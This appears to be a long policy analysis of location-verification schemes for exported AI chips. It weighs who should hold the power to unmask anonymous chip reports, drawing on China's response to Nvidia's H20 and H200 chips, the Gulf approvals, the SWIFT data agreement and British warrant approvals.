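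CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, regardless of who does the reporting. This sensibly addresses the concern that a seller might overlook its customers' smuggling. It does little to reassure a foreign owner who worries about the US government, because BIS could withdraw certification from an operator that refused its requests. A count of blocs should therefore group the operator with the US government.

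CSET's arrangement does, however, begin to divide the information usefully. The server operator measures where a chip is, while the reporting entity knows where it should be. If the chips signed anonymously, the operator would see locations without names, and neither party could follow a particular chip without the other's information. CSET does not propose anonymous signing, but its division of labour would make it easier to add.

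### Company control and industry objections

CAIS Action Fund argues that the bill leaves companies in charge. It says that companies receive the location data, that they notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that no agency gets a live feed. It also points out that Nvidia already collects more revealing data about its customers' machines, such as their power consumption.

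This fairly describes how Cotton's reporting duty would have worked, and Commerce may well choose to run the system that way, but the text does not require it to. The Secretary may verify locations by any appropriate means and record the location of each chip, and so could ask for a regular feed of locations. CAIS Action Fund also overstates the kill-switch clause when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. And a customer who lets Nvidia read a power meter has not agreed to tell the US government where its machines are.

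The group makes a better case against comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing, and it needs no new hardware. But the Clipper Chip is still relevant to the question of who should hold the power. Its designers split each device's key between two escrow agents so that neither could decrypt alone, but both agents were parts of the US government. The split might have restrained a rogue official, but it would not have protected a foreign customer from that government.

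Newsroom America reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates untested and potentially infeasible. Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private counters the claim of infeasibility, and CAIS Action Fund adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Neither addresses the objection that nobody has tested the system at scale. A letter from technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a trap because no one can validate a global system without deploying it. CSET's proposed trial period seems to offer a solution, since companies would gain experience before BIS settled on one method.

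The trade associations also objected that many data centres are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and cannot answer pings. For these sites, the bill allows on-site audits and company attestations instead. Verification there would depend on inspectors reading serial numbers, so no signature scheme would keep the chips anonymous.

Another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, warned that tracking could make American chip firms less competitive. Supporters answer that governments can safely allow more exports once they can see where chips go. Huizenga's amendment goes some way towards this by requiring Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with approved mechanisms. But a recommendation would not itself license any exports, and buyers would have to accept the monitoring before learning whether more exports would follow.

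Hoefer raised a security objection that the usual reply does not answer. CAIS Action Fund says location checks would use attestation channels already built into the chips. That may well keep the chips secure, but it would not protect the government's list of every exported AI chip, with its location and user. The list would be an attractive target for any hostile intelligence service. If the reports were anonymous and nobody compiled the list, a thief who broke into the servers could still learn where the data centres are, but would find it harder to work out which buyer's chips were in them.

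### Adding anonymity and a second holder

The main reason to consider changing the design is to protect trust abroad. When the bill first appeared, CSIS asked in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

Chipmakers could put all chips licensed for Malaysia into one group, and each chip could answer pings with the group's anonymous signature. The servers could time the replies as before, because timing does not depend on knowing which chip answered. A Malaysian signature from a chip near a server in Hong Kong would reveal a violation, and the holders would then unmask that one report. Commerce would get the evidence that the June amendment requires without receiving a list of every chip's movements.

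To make this meaningful, Congress would have to give something up, for instance by limiting Commerce's record to sales and licences and barring the department from collecting the same locations by other routes.

Smuggled chips that don't report at all are a bigger problem. Anonymous reports can at best show how many chips in a group are missing, and a national group might include dozens of buyers. Grouping chips by buyer would narrow the search. The server operator could keep the detailed locations to itself and tell Commerce only how many of a buyer's chips had passed the location check.

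If the count fell short, the export licence could require the buyer to account for every chip, by serial number, within a week or two. An honest buyer with a broken server would temporarily lose some privacy, and a buyer that had sold chips on would have to explain why they were missing. None of this would require the holders' consent, so Commerce could pursue missing chips even if the panel were slow or divided, provided that the rules let it question the buyer without going through the panel.

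Investigations of smuggling networks would suffer more. Huizenga's amendment asks Commerce to consider how better mechanisms could "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries". That means noticing that chips from several unrelated buyers all passed through the same reseller before they moved. An investigator with the full record could search for such patterns, but having to justify each unmasking separately would mean finding them later, if at all. Sales records would still help.

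The panel's ability to slow the government depends on who sits on it. If the rule required both Commerce and a US judge, the judge could refuse weak requests and would record the reasons. Urgent cases would need a judge on call, since smugglers can move servers in a few days. This would protect American companies, but a foreign government would still see two holders whom Washington might direct.

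A host state with a required share could stop an unmasking altogether, perhaps to protect a local firm that had resold chips. Commerce could respond by treating the refusal as a failed check and using its power to vary requirements by region and company to demand inspections there. It could also turn down the next export licence. A host that expects to buy more American chips would have to weigh the reseller's interests against its own future supply, but one that has stopped buying them, or can make its own, would have much less to lose by refusing.

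## China and Nvidia's H20 chip: the host state as holder

China has gone further than any other host state in rejecting American AI chips, partly, its regulators said, because the United States might track them. Nobody had offered China a share in any power to identify those chips, so its reaction shows how a large host state behaves when it thinks the exporting government holds that power alone.

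### The summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of its Hopper chips, to stay within American export limits for China. The US government blocked its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that about two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company.

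The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the 31 July notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents, but did not name a particular flaw.

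The main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review, since a summons is not a penalty in Chinese law and the available fines, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), were trivial for a company of its size. In 2023 the CAC took less than two months to fail the American memory maker Micron in such a review. Micron lost its sales to operators of critical infrastructure, and private Chinese companies became wary of it too.

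Nvidia denied the same evening that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. A few days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* contrasted hardwired controls with optional software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". That distinction has weakened now that foreign neoclouds have to run Nvidia's monitoring software. Even at the time it offered little reassurance, because Nvidia could vouch for the chips it had already made but not for what Washington might require in later ones. On 5 August, Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior American official on possible "software or physical changes" to chips for tracking.

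The two sides were also partly talking about different things. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports software experts' view that a location check need not compromise a chip's security. A chip can therefore be free of backdoors and still be trackable, and the CAC had asked about both. Documents could hardly have settled the matter, since they can't prove that a hidden function is absent. A host that accepted a share of the unmasking power would face the same difficulty, because its share protects nothing if the chip also identifies itself by a route the host doesn't know about.

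### From guidance to a stockpile in Hong Kong

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged using it for government and national-security work. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November, officials were reportedly telling state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

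In January 2026 the United States began to consider, case by case, licences to sell China the H200, a Hopper chip much stronger than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, sets out the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Each chip had to pass through a US laboratory, which let the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Sellers had to document downstream users, restrict resale and disclose who would use the chips remotely. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

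Beijing added its own conditions. Tang and Tran cite reports that it let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio. By July 2026, officials were telling companies that they could have a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, but should prefer Chinese processors to run them.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the previous quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops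 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress didn't say why shipments had stopped or for how long.

Tracking does not explain all of this. Tang and Tran say that Nvidia's location software appears to be limited to Blackwell-class chips, and the H200 belongs to an older generation. AsiaOne attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Tracking was not the only irritant in 2025 either. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two US cabinet secretaries belittled the chip and said that selling it would help to hold back Huawei. Giving China a share in the unmasking power would answer the complaint about surveillance, but China would still depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

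### TCM: an earlier refusal

China had already rejected one foreign scheme for giving computers a certified identity, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a small security chip that stores keys and signs statements about what software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group, whose leading members were mostly American companies, wrote the standard. The version used in the 2000s relied on a fixed set of algorithms, mainly RSA and SHA-1, and each chip's identity depended on a key that its manufacturer installed or certified.

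Chinese law at the time required state approval for commercial encryption products, and computer makers commonly shipped machines to China with the TPM disabled or missing. In 2007 the state's cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Chinese companies make the TCM, which does much the same job as the TPM but uses Chinese algorithms (now called SM2, SM3 and SM4).

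The two systems later moved closer together. TPM 2.0, an international standard since 2015, lets a manufacturer choose among algorithms, including the Chinese ones, and Chinese companies now make TPM 2.0 chips. China had objected to foreigners choosing the algorithms and certifying the identities, not to machines attesting to their own state.

Foreign manufacturers did not normally keep copies of a TPM's private key, but China was unwilling to take their word for it. If invited into an unmasking scheme, the Chinese government would probably ask again for algorithms it has approved, its own hardware for its own share, and some way to watch the factory that makes the chips' keys.

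The precedent is limited because AI chips are far harder to replace than security modules. A security module costs about a dollar and several Chinese companies can make one, so China gave up very little by waiting.

### What a host can ask for

A host state can refuse the chips. The exporting government then loses the sale and any ability to monitor the computing capacity the host builds instead, because a Huawei chip has no American certificate and does not communicate with an American server. It also loses future leverage. Tang and Tran argue that the monitoring is enforceable because China depends on American chips, and that each extra layer of monitoring can shorten the period of dependence.

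A host can demand a share of the power to unmask a chip. What the exporter gives up depends on the rule. If Washington can compel enough of the other holders to unmask a chip without the host, the host's share makes no difference. A host that understands this will ask for a rule that requires its share for every unmasking. The exporter then loses the power to act alone, and it also loses secrecy, since it has to tell the host which report it finds suspicious and probably why.

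*Notice of each unmasking* is a fairly small demand if the notice comes afterwards. The host learns how often the exporter uses the power and against whom, and can protest. The exporter loses some secrecy about its investigations, and over time the host may work out what triggers an investigation. Advance notice would hamper the exporter much more, because a smuggler with a friend in the ministry could move the servers within days. A week's warning might do as much damage as a veto.

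If the exporting government controls enough shares to unmask a chip by itself, the host must rely on that government's promise to notify it. A more reliable arrangement would require a share from a holder outside both governments, who would log every request and send the log to the host after a fixed delay. The host could instead ask to have one of its own agencies check each request, as the European Union did for American requests for bank data.

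The last option is to *keep the records on the host's soil*. If the only copy of the issuer's table, or of the later sales and customer records, is in the host country, the exporter can open a report and still not learn who has the chip. China has little need to negotiate for this, because its Data Security Law of 2021 already forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The exporter can partly protect itself by keeping its own copy of the factory table and the record of the first sale, but the host controls all later records.

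### Why a veto can defeat export control

A scheme can give the veto to a state other than the one that gains from the smuggling. If a chip from Malaysia's signing group turns up in Shenzhen, the scheme could require Malaysia's share to unmask it and give China no say. Malaysia would then have to consider how refusing might affect its own future supply of chips.

The United States also licenses some chips for use in China. An approved Chinese company could pass some of its H200s to a military laboratory across town, and a location check accurate only to the country would not detect the transfer. American investigators would need a more precise location and the chip's identity. If identifying the chip required China's share, they would have to ask the Chinese government to help enforce American law against its own army.

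*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 while on a US export blacklist. A single purchase doesn't prove a state policy, but a buyer that leaves a trail in procurement records can't be very afraid of its own authorities. Tang and Tran call it "structurally very difficult" to verify end use inside China, and giving Beijing a formal veto would make it harder.

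In a treaty between rivals, each state would be a host, and neither may be willing to sign without a veto over the unmasking of chips on its own soil. A state that cheats could use that veto to hide. The veto is tolerable because the other side can see a refusal and respond by demanding an inspection, refusing in turn, or leaving the treaty. A cheating state therefore risks losing the other side's restraint.

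An exporting government's only comparable reply is to stop selling. Threatening to restrict sales has worked on China before. American officials can inspect a Chinese buyer's premises only if China's Ministry of Commerce agrees. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a host government held up such a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on a list that makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, the buyer could go on the much harsher Entity List. The ministry began to cooperate, and in August 2023 Commerce took 27 Chinese organisations off the milder list after successful checks.

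China had a veto over inspections, but it mostly stopped using it when its companies risked losing supplies they wanted. The threat of losing supplies is less effective against a government that is leaving 600,000 licensed chips in storage.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy for data centres but no AI chip industry to match Huawei's. In November 2025 the United States let G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) that the department's export-control bureau would monitor compliance.

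Commerce did not spell out the requirements in its announcement, so it is hard to judge from outside how closely it watches the machines. The companies report, however, and Washington checks. There is no public sign that either Gulf government asked for a say in how the United States uses the reports, or for notice when it acts on them. In The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), the Emirati ambassador to Washington welcomed the decision as a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership".

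G42 had also given up its main alternative beforehand. Its chief executive said in late 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with American partners while using it. That made G42 a more acceptable customer but left it with no other supplier to use as leverage in a negotiation.

The Emirates have since won better terms. On 10 July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for AI chips going to the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business Core42 (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The country was the first Arab state to receive this trusted status, known as A:5 (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*, 2026). The Commerce Department's published reasons, which had little to do with chips, were decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirates' part in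 the war that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

A host can therefore gain leverage without making any chips, if the exporter needs the host for something else. But the Emirates gained only easier access, with no control over what the United States may learn. Core42 presumably falls under the monitoring that Nvidia imposed on foreign GPU rental companies in November.

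### Alternative supply as leverage

The strength of a host's threat to refuse American chips depends on the supply it would have without them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate part of China's supply. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 flagship chips that would give the same performance.

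| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, in operation | 81,000 (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000) |
| Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for one Gulf company | about 87,500 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre | about 1.1 million |

In the Gulf figure, each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, which Cottier and Bye rate at about 2.5 H100s. In the Hong Kong figure, each H200 counts as one H100, because the two chips calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory.

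On these numbers, Beijing is leaving the equivalent of more than seven Horingers in storage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year. The stockpile equals between half and four-fifths of that output, depending on whether Huawei's chips are rated like the 910C or the newer Ascend 950. The policy is raising costs for Chinese companies. AsiaOne's sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

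China can bear this because it can fall back on domestic chips. Huawei and other local makers have overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). But they cannot meet demand. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main constraint until about 2028 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

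China could refuse monitoring without matching Nvidia's worldwide output, though, as long as it met enough of its own demand for chips to tolerate the shortfall. Its government has shown that it will tolerate a large one.

The Gulf states have no such fallback. Huawei has little to sell foreign buyers at present, though Transformer reports the argument that tracking could drive them to it. The Chinese business outlet 金角财经 reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said its Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand and the company had no plans for now to expand fully overseas. Shilov had reported the same retreat in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). To match the approval G42 received, Huawei would have had to supply about 115,000 of its 910C chips, an eighth of the number it had sold by March 2026.

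This could change if Huawei one day has chips to spare. A Gulf government could then ask Washington for notice of each unmasking, or for a share of the power to unmask, and could buy from Huawei if Washington refused. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, has published software that lets programmers use the same interface for Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes switching easier for anyone who can get the hardware.

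## The SWIFT bank-data agreement: one government asks, another's agency checks

Since 2010, a European agency has checked each US government request for sensitive records of international payments from Europe before the request takes effect. No host of American chips is known to have obtained a similar check. The records come from SWIFT, a cooperative of banks headquartered near Brussels, which carries the messages in which banks instruct each other to pay. A message typically gives the names of the payer and the recipient, their account numbers and the amount.

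### How Europe got a say

Shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages in bulk. SWIFT, a Belgian company, kept all its relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The Treasury could demand the American copy under American law without asking any European government.

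The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law. Facing conflicting American and European legal demands, SWIFT split its storage into separate European and American zones from 1 January 2010. Messages for European banks would normally stay at data centres in the Netherlands and Switzerland, as an opinion article in The Hill explains, so the Treasury needed European consent to keep receiving them.

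European governments signed an interim deal on 30 November 2009. The next day, the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a vote on such agreements. The deal took effect on 1 February 2010, before the Parliament had voted, as its Greens/EFA group pointed out. Ten days later the Parliament refused its consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a database of its proceedings. *EU, US to share banking data in terror probes* (Wielaard, 2010) reported that the United States then agreed to "major concessions" on privacy. The Parliament accepted a revised agreement on 8 July, and it came into force on 1 August.

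The Parliament's refusal mattered because SWIFT had already moved the data. If a complete copy had stayed in the United States, the Treasury could have carried on as before.

### The request, the check and the search

CVCE's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2013) reproduces the treaty. Under Article 4, the Treasury serves an order on SWIFT and at the same time sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The order must identify the data as clearly as possible, show why the Treasury needs them, and be as narrow as possible. It may not cover data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers in Europe.

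Europol checks whether the order meets these conditions. The order covers types of message and geographic regions, not individual suspects, so Europol doesn't judge whether a particular person deserves suspicion. The order becomes binding inside the EU once Europol confirms it, and SWIFT must then send the data directly to the Treasury. The bulk transfer therefore works like a 2-of-2 rule, with Washington holding one share and Europe the other.

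The Treasury then stores the messages and searches them. Article 5 forbids data mining and requires existing evidence that the subject of each search has a link to terrorism. Article 12 lets independent overseers watch searches as they happen, ask analysts to justify them, and block any that appear to break the rules. SWIFT appoints three full-time overseers, and the European Commission appoints its own, subject to American agreement and security clearance. An overseer does not generally review a search that a colleague has already picked, so the EU's appointee may never examine many of the searches.

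An overseer has less power than the holder of a required share, because an analyst can run a search without waiting for the overseer's approval. The Treasury partly makes up for this by passing nothing on until the overseers have finished checking, which they do within one working day.

### Three years of figures

The sixth joint EU–US review of the agreement covers December 2018 to November 2021.

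| | Number |
|---|---|
| American requests for data | 33 |
| Requests that Europol confirmed | 33 |
| Searches by Treasury analysts | 29,807 |
| Searches that overseers queried | 697 (2.3%) |
| Searches that overseers blocked | 114 (0.4%) |
| Searches that the EU's reviewers examined | 20 (0.07%) |

The overseers blocked the 114 searches because the search terms were too broad. So they use their power, though blocking about one search in 260 could mean either that the analysts are careful or that the overseers are lenient.

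The reviewers found no violations in the 20 searches they examined, but the sample was small. If 5% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no violations more than a third of the time. The Treasury also withheld some information about the sampled searches because of ongoing investigations. The reviewers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury read their report before publication to identify anything classified.

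Europol took two days on average to check a request, which is encouraging for chips because an exporter will worry that a foreign check would take too long. But Europol was reading much the same document every month, while each suspicious chip would involve new facts.

### The 2011 criticism and what changed

The Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of national data-protection officials who oversaw Europol, first inspected Europol's checks in November 2010 and reported problems the following March. *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that the inspectors found all four requests they examined abstract and aimed at broad types of data. They concluded that nobody could properly check such requests against the treaty. American officials had also given Europol information orally, so the inspectors could not tell whether that information had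 filled the gaps.

Europol had approved every request anyway. EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* reports that Alexander Alvaro, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, said Europol seemed to be just "rubberstamping" them.

The paperwork has improved a great deal since then. During the sixth review period, a request averaged 136 pages and included recent examples of terrorist threats. Europol's complete file on each request, including its data protection officer's advice and its formal decision, averaged 155 pages. The EU's data-protection supervisor inspected the process in February 2019, and its report, EDPS (2019), found that Europol handled the checks well overall. Europol's staff also drew on their own knowledge of terrorism when judging whether the Treasury needed the data.

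The same inspection found weaknesses that remained even though the documents had grown longer. Every year the Treasury analyses which countries and message types have been most useful, and uses the results to justify its requests. Europol had never seen this analysis and trusted the Treasury's account of it. Little changed from one request to the next, but the Treasury didn't mark the changes, so a reader could easily miss a new item. No one checked that the Treasury had sent Europol and SWIFT the same document. The inspectors wrote that on this point "everything relies on trust" in the Treasury's integrity and its ability to avoid mistakes.

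Mismatched documents would matter less for chips, because a holder's partial result in Ghadafi's scheme works for only one report. But the holder would still have to decide whether to believe the exporter's reasons for suspicion, which may rest on intelligence the exporter won't share.

Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States* quotes the supervisory body's observation in 2012 that Europol, which approves the requests, neither sees the data nor knows how much SWIFT transfers. A decade later the Treasury still refused to give detailed volumes because it said terrorists could work out which messages and regions to avoid. By then the supervisory body had concluded that the problem lay partly in the programme itself, since a request for bulk data can only be narrowed so far. It left legislators to decide whether to send the United States records that mostly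 concern people under no suspicion, according to Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*.

The changes since 2011 therefore dealt with the complaint that Europol had too little in writing to check, but they didn't enable Europol to establish that a request is as narrow as possible. The Treasury's evaluation for 2019 and 2020 recommended dropping two message types and three jurisdictions and adding three other jurisdictions, but this came from the Treasury's own analysis, not a European refusal.

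### A checker with something to gain

Europe also benefits from the searches, because its authorities can ask the Treasury to search the data for them. Europol handles nearly all of these requests. They rose from 15 in the agreement's first six months (2.5 a month) to 508 in the three years covered by the sixth review (14 a month). Europol itself initiated 52 of the 508. In return, European investigators received 47,845 leads, each a summary of a relevant transaction.

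Europol therefore has a reason to keep the data transfers going. The European Commission says Europol's cooperation with American investigators must stay separate from its checking role, but the same agency does both. A judge would gain less from the leads, though judicial approval has its own weaknesses.

The benefits probably also explain why the agreement has lasted. In 2013 press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents said that the US National Security Agency had gained access to SWIFT's network. If so, the United States had a second route to the records, which Europol's check did not cover. The European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for suspending the agreement, but the Commission accepted American assurances and kept it going. For the sixth review, the Treasury repeated the assurances that the US government had not collected messages from SWIFT in the EU except as the agreement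 allows. As worded, these assurances do not cover messages that an agency might obtain from a bank.

Parliament had hoped for a more lasting safeguard. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported in 2010 that Parliament's support depended mainly on a planned European system that would search the data in Europe and send the Americans only the relevant records. In February 2026, the European Commission was still referring to a "future EU Financial Data Retrieval System" (European Commission, 2026). A host state that accepts monitoring now in exchange for local control later may wait just as long.

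### Watching and cutting off

SWIFT is a leading example in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that a bank gains most by joining the network other banks already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can turn other countries' dependence on the hub into power over them.

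Farrell and Newman distinguish two forms of this power. The panopticon effect is the ability to watch what others do by collecting information at the hub. They took the name from Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every inmate. The chokepoint effect is the ability to shut others out of the hub or punish them by threatening to.

The Treasury's programme is an example of the panopticon effect, while Iran experienced the chokepoint effect. In 2012, while the US Congress was considering sanctions against SWIFT, the EU ordered the company to disconnect Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. Most were reconnected after the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and again threatened SWIFT. The EU opposed the American sanctions and forbade European companies to comply with them, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway. Europol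 had been checking American requests for data for eight years by then, but that role gave the EU no say over who could use the network.

The same distinction applies to AI chips. Most buyers of advanced chips depend on Nvidia, over which the United States has authority. Washington can watch buyers through the company's records and monitoring software, and it can cut them off by refusing export licences. If a host state holds a required share of the unmasking power, Washington can no longer identify the chip behind an anonymous report on its own. But it can still block the next sale, because it doesn't need to know which chip sent a report to refuse a licence.

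Limiting an exporter's power to watch may even lead it to cut buyers off more often. Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia reports from near Hong Kong, and Malaysia withholds its share. Washington then can't identify the chip, so it may hold up licences for every Malaysian buyer, when it might otherwise have punished only the company that bought the chip. An honest data-centre operator in Johor could be worse off than if its government had agreed to the unmasking.

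A state can also use its power to exclude others to get information from them. Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* describes how European countries that reject American demands for data could lose visa-free travel to the United States. Washington has already made disclosure of remote users a condition of licences to sell the H200 chip to China. A host's share would offer limited protection if the exporter could make the next shipment depend on how the host uses that share.

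Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a hub to look for ways around it, and China's preference for domestic chips fits that expectation.

### Where chips differ from payments

The most important difference is that the payment records sat with one company, while chips sit in many data centres on the host's soil. A European bank could keep its messages from the Treasury only by leaving SWIFT or sending them another way. A host state, whether or not it holds a share, can order a data centre to block reports from its chips, or can disconnect the machines. An exporter would notice the missing reports but could not make the chips send them.

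An unmasking scheme can also give the host a more precise check than Europol has. Europol approves a bulk transfer, and the Treasury may then keep the readable messages for up to five years. Once the data is transferred, Europe relies on overseers, auditors and the Treasury's good conduct. In September 2020 the Treasury found that it had kept some data beyond the limit. Staff had saved a copy by mistake while moving files between storage systems, even though an auditor was watching. Nobody could search the copy, and the Treasury deleted it within a week, but Europol's approval offered no protection against such an error. With a group signature, the exporter could store millions of anonymous reports and would still need enough shares to identify the chip behind each one.

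In other respects, a chip host is worse off than the EU was. SWIFT answers to Belgian and EU law as well as American law, and it needed a treaty to comply with both. Malaysia has no comparable authority over Nvidia, so it would have to use its control of the data centres and its value as a customer as leverage.

The EU and the United States also both wanted to catch terrorists, whereas a host state may see little to gain from helping Washington trace chips that a local company has resold, especially if the trade brings in money. It might cooperate more readily if it could request unmaskings too, for instance to find chips stolen from a data centre. Each government would then need the other's consent for some unmaskings.

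## British surveillance warrants and shared internet keys: judges and independent trustees as holders

Europol checks American requests for bank data, but it also uses the leads they produce. Judges and volunteers who guard a key for others have less to gain from approving a request. Since 2018, judges have checked British surveillance warrants to decide whether they are justified. Since 2010, volunteer engineers from around the world have helped guard the key on which the internet's signed address book depends, mainly by making sure that nobody uses it in secret. An unmasking panel would have to both judge requests and prevent secret use of its key.

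### Britain's double lock

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister must conclude that a warrant is necessary and proportionate before letting an intelligence agency intercept someone's messages. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews those conclusions. British officials call this the "double lock" because the warrant normally takes effect only if the minister and the commissioner both approve it. Warrants to hack a phone or computer, which the Act calls equipment interference, work the same way, except that a police chief takes the minister's place when the police apply.

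The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review. A court following them ordinarily asks whether an official decided lawfully and reasonably, an easier test to pass than whether the judge would have made the same decision. The Act also requires the commissioner to take enough care to meet its privacy duties. A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to reconsider the decision.

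In law, this is a 2-of-2 rule, but nothing physically stops an agency with access to a cable from listening without a warrant. A judge who held a required share of the unmasking power would be in a stronger position, because nobody could identify the chip from its report until the judge used that share.

In an emergency, a minister can issue the warrant first and tell a commissioner afterwards. The commissioner has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. Temporary pandemic regulations extended this to the ninth working day in March 2020. A refusal ends the warrant, and the minister cannot appeal the decision or renew the warrant. The agency must stop the surveillance as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected. Anything the agency did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful.

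Agencies often use urgent warrants. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that 264 of 3,058 interception warrants and 565 of 3,028 hacking warrants were urgent.

The urgent procedure would work badly for chips. A government could unmask a chip before asking the judge only if the judge's share were not required. Destroying the evidence, as an agency can with a recording, would also achieve little because officials would remember that the chip belonged to a particular data centre in Johor. Keeping a judge on call would be a safer way to handle urgent cases.

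### Thirteen refusals

The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, all in four categories.

| Type of application | Considered | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Hacking of a target's equipment | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |
| Holding a class of large personal datasets | 90 | 89 | 1 |

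For interception and hacking together, that is about one refusal in 680. A low refusal rate is weak evidence that the judges approve whatever they see. In 93 cases the commissioners asked the applicant for clarification before deciding, and they approved most of these applications after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. A count of refusals leaves out those changes, as well as the applications that officials never sent because they expected a refusal.

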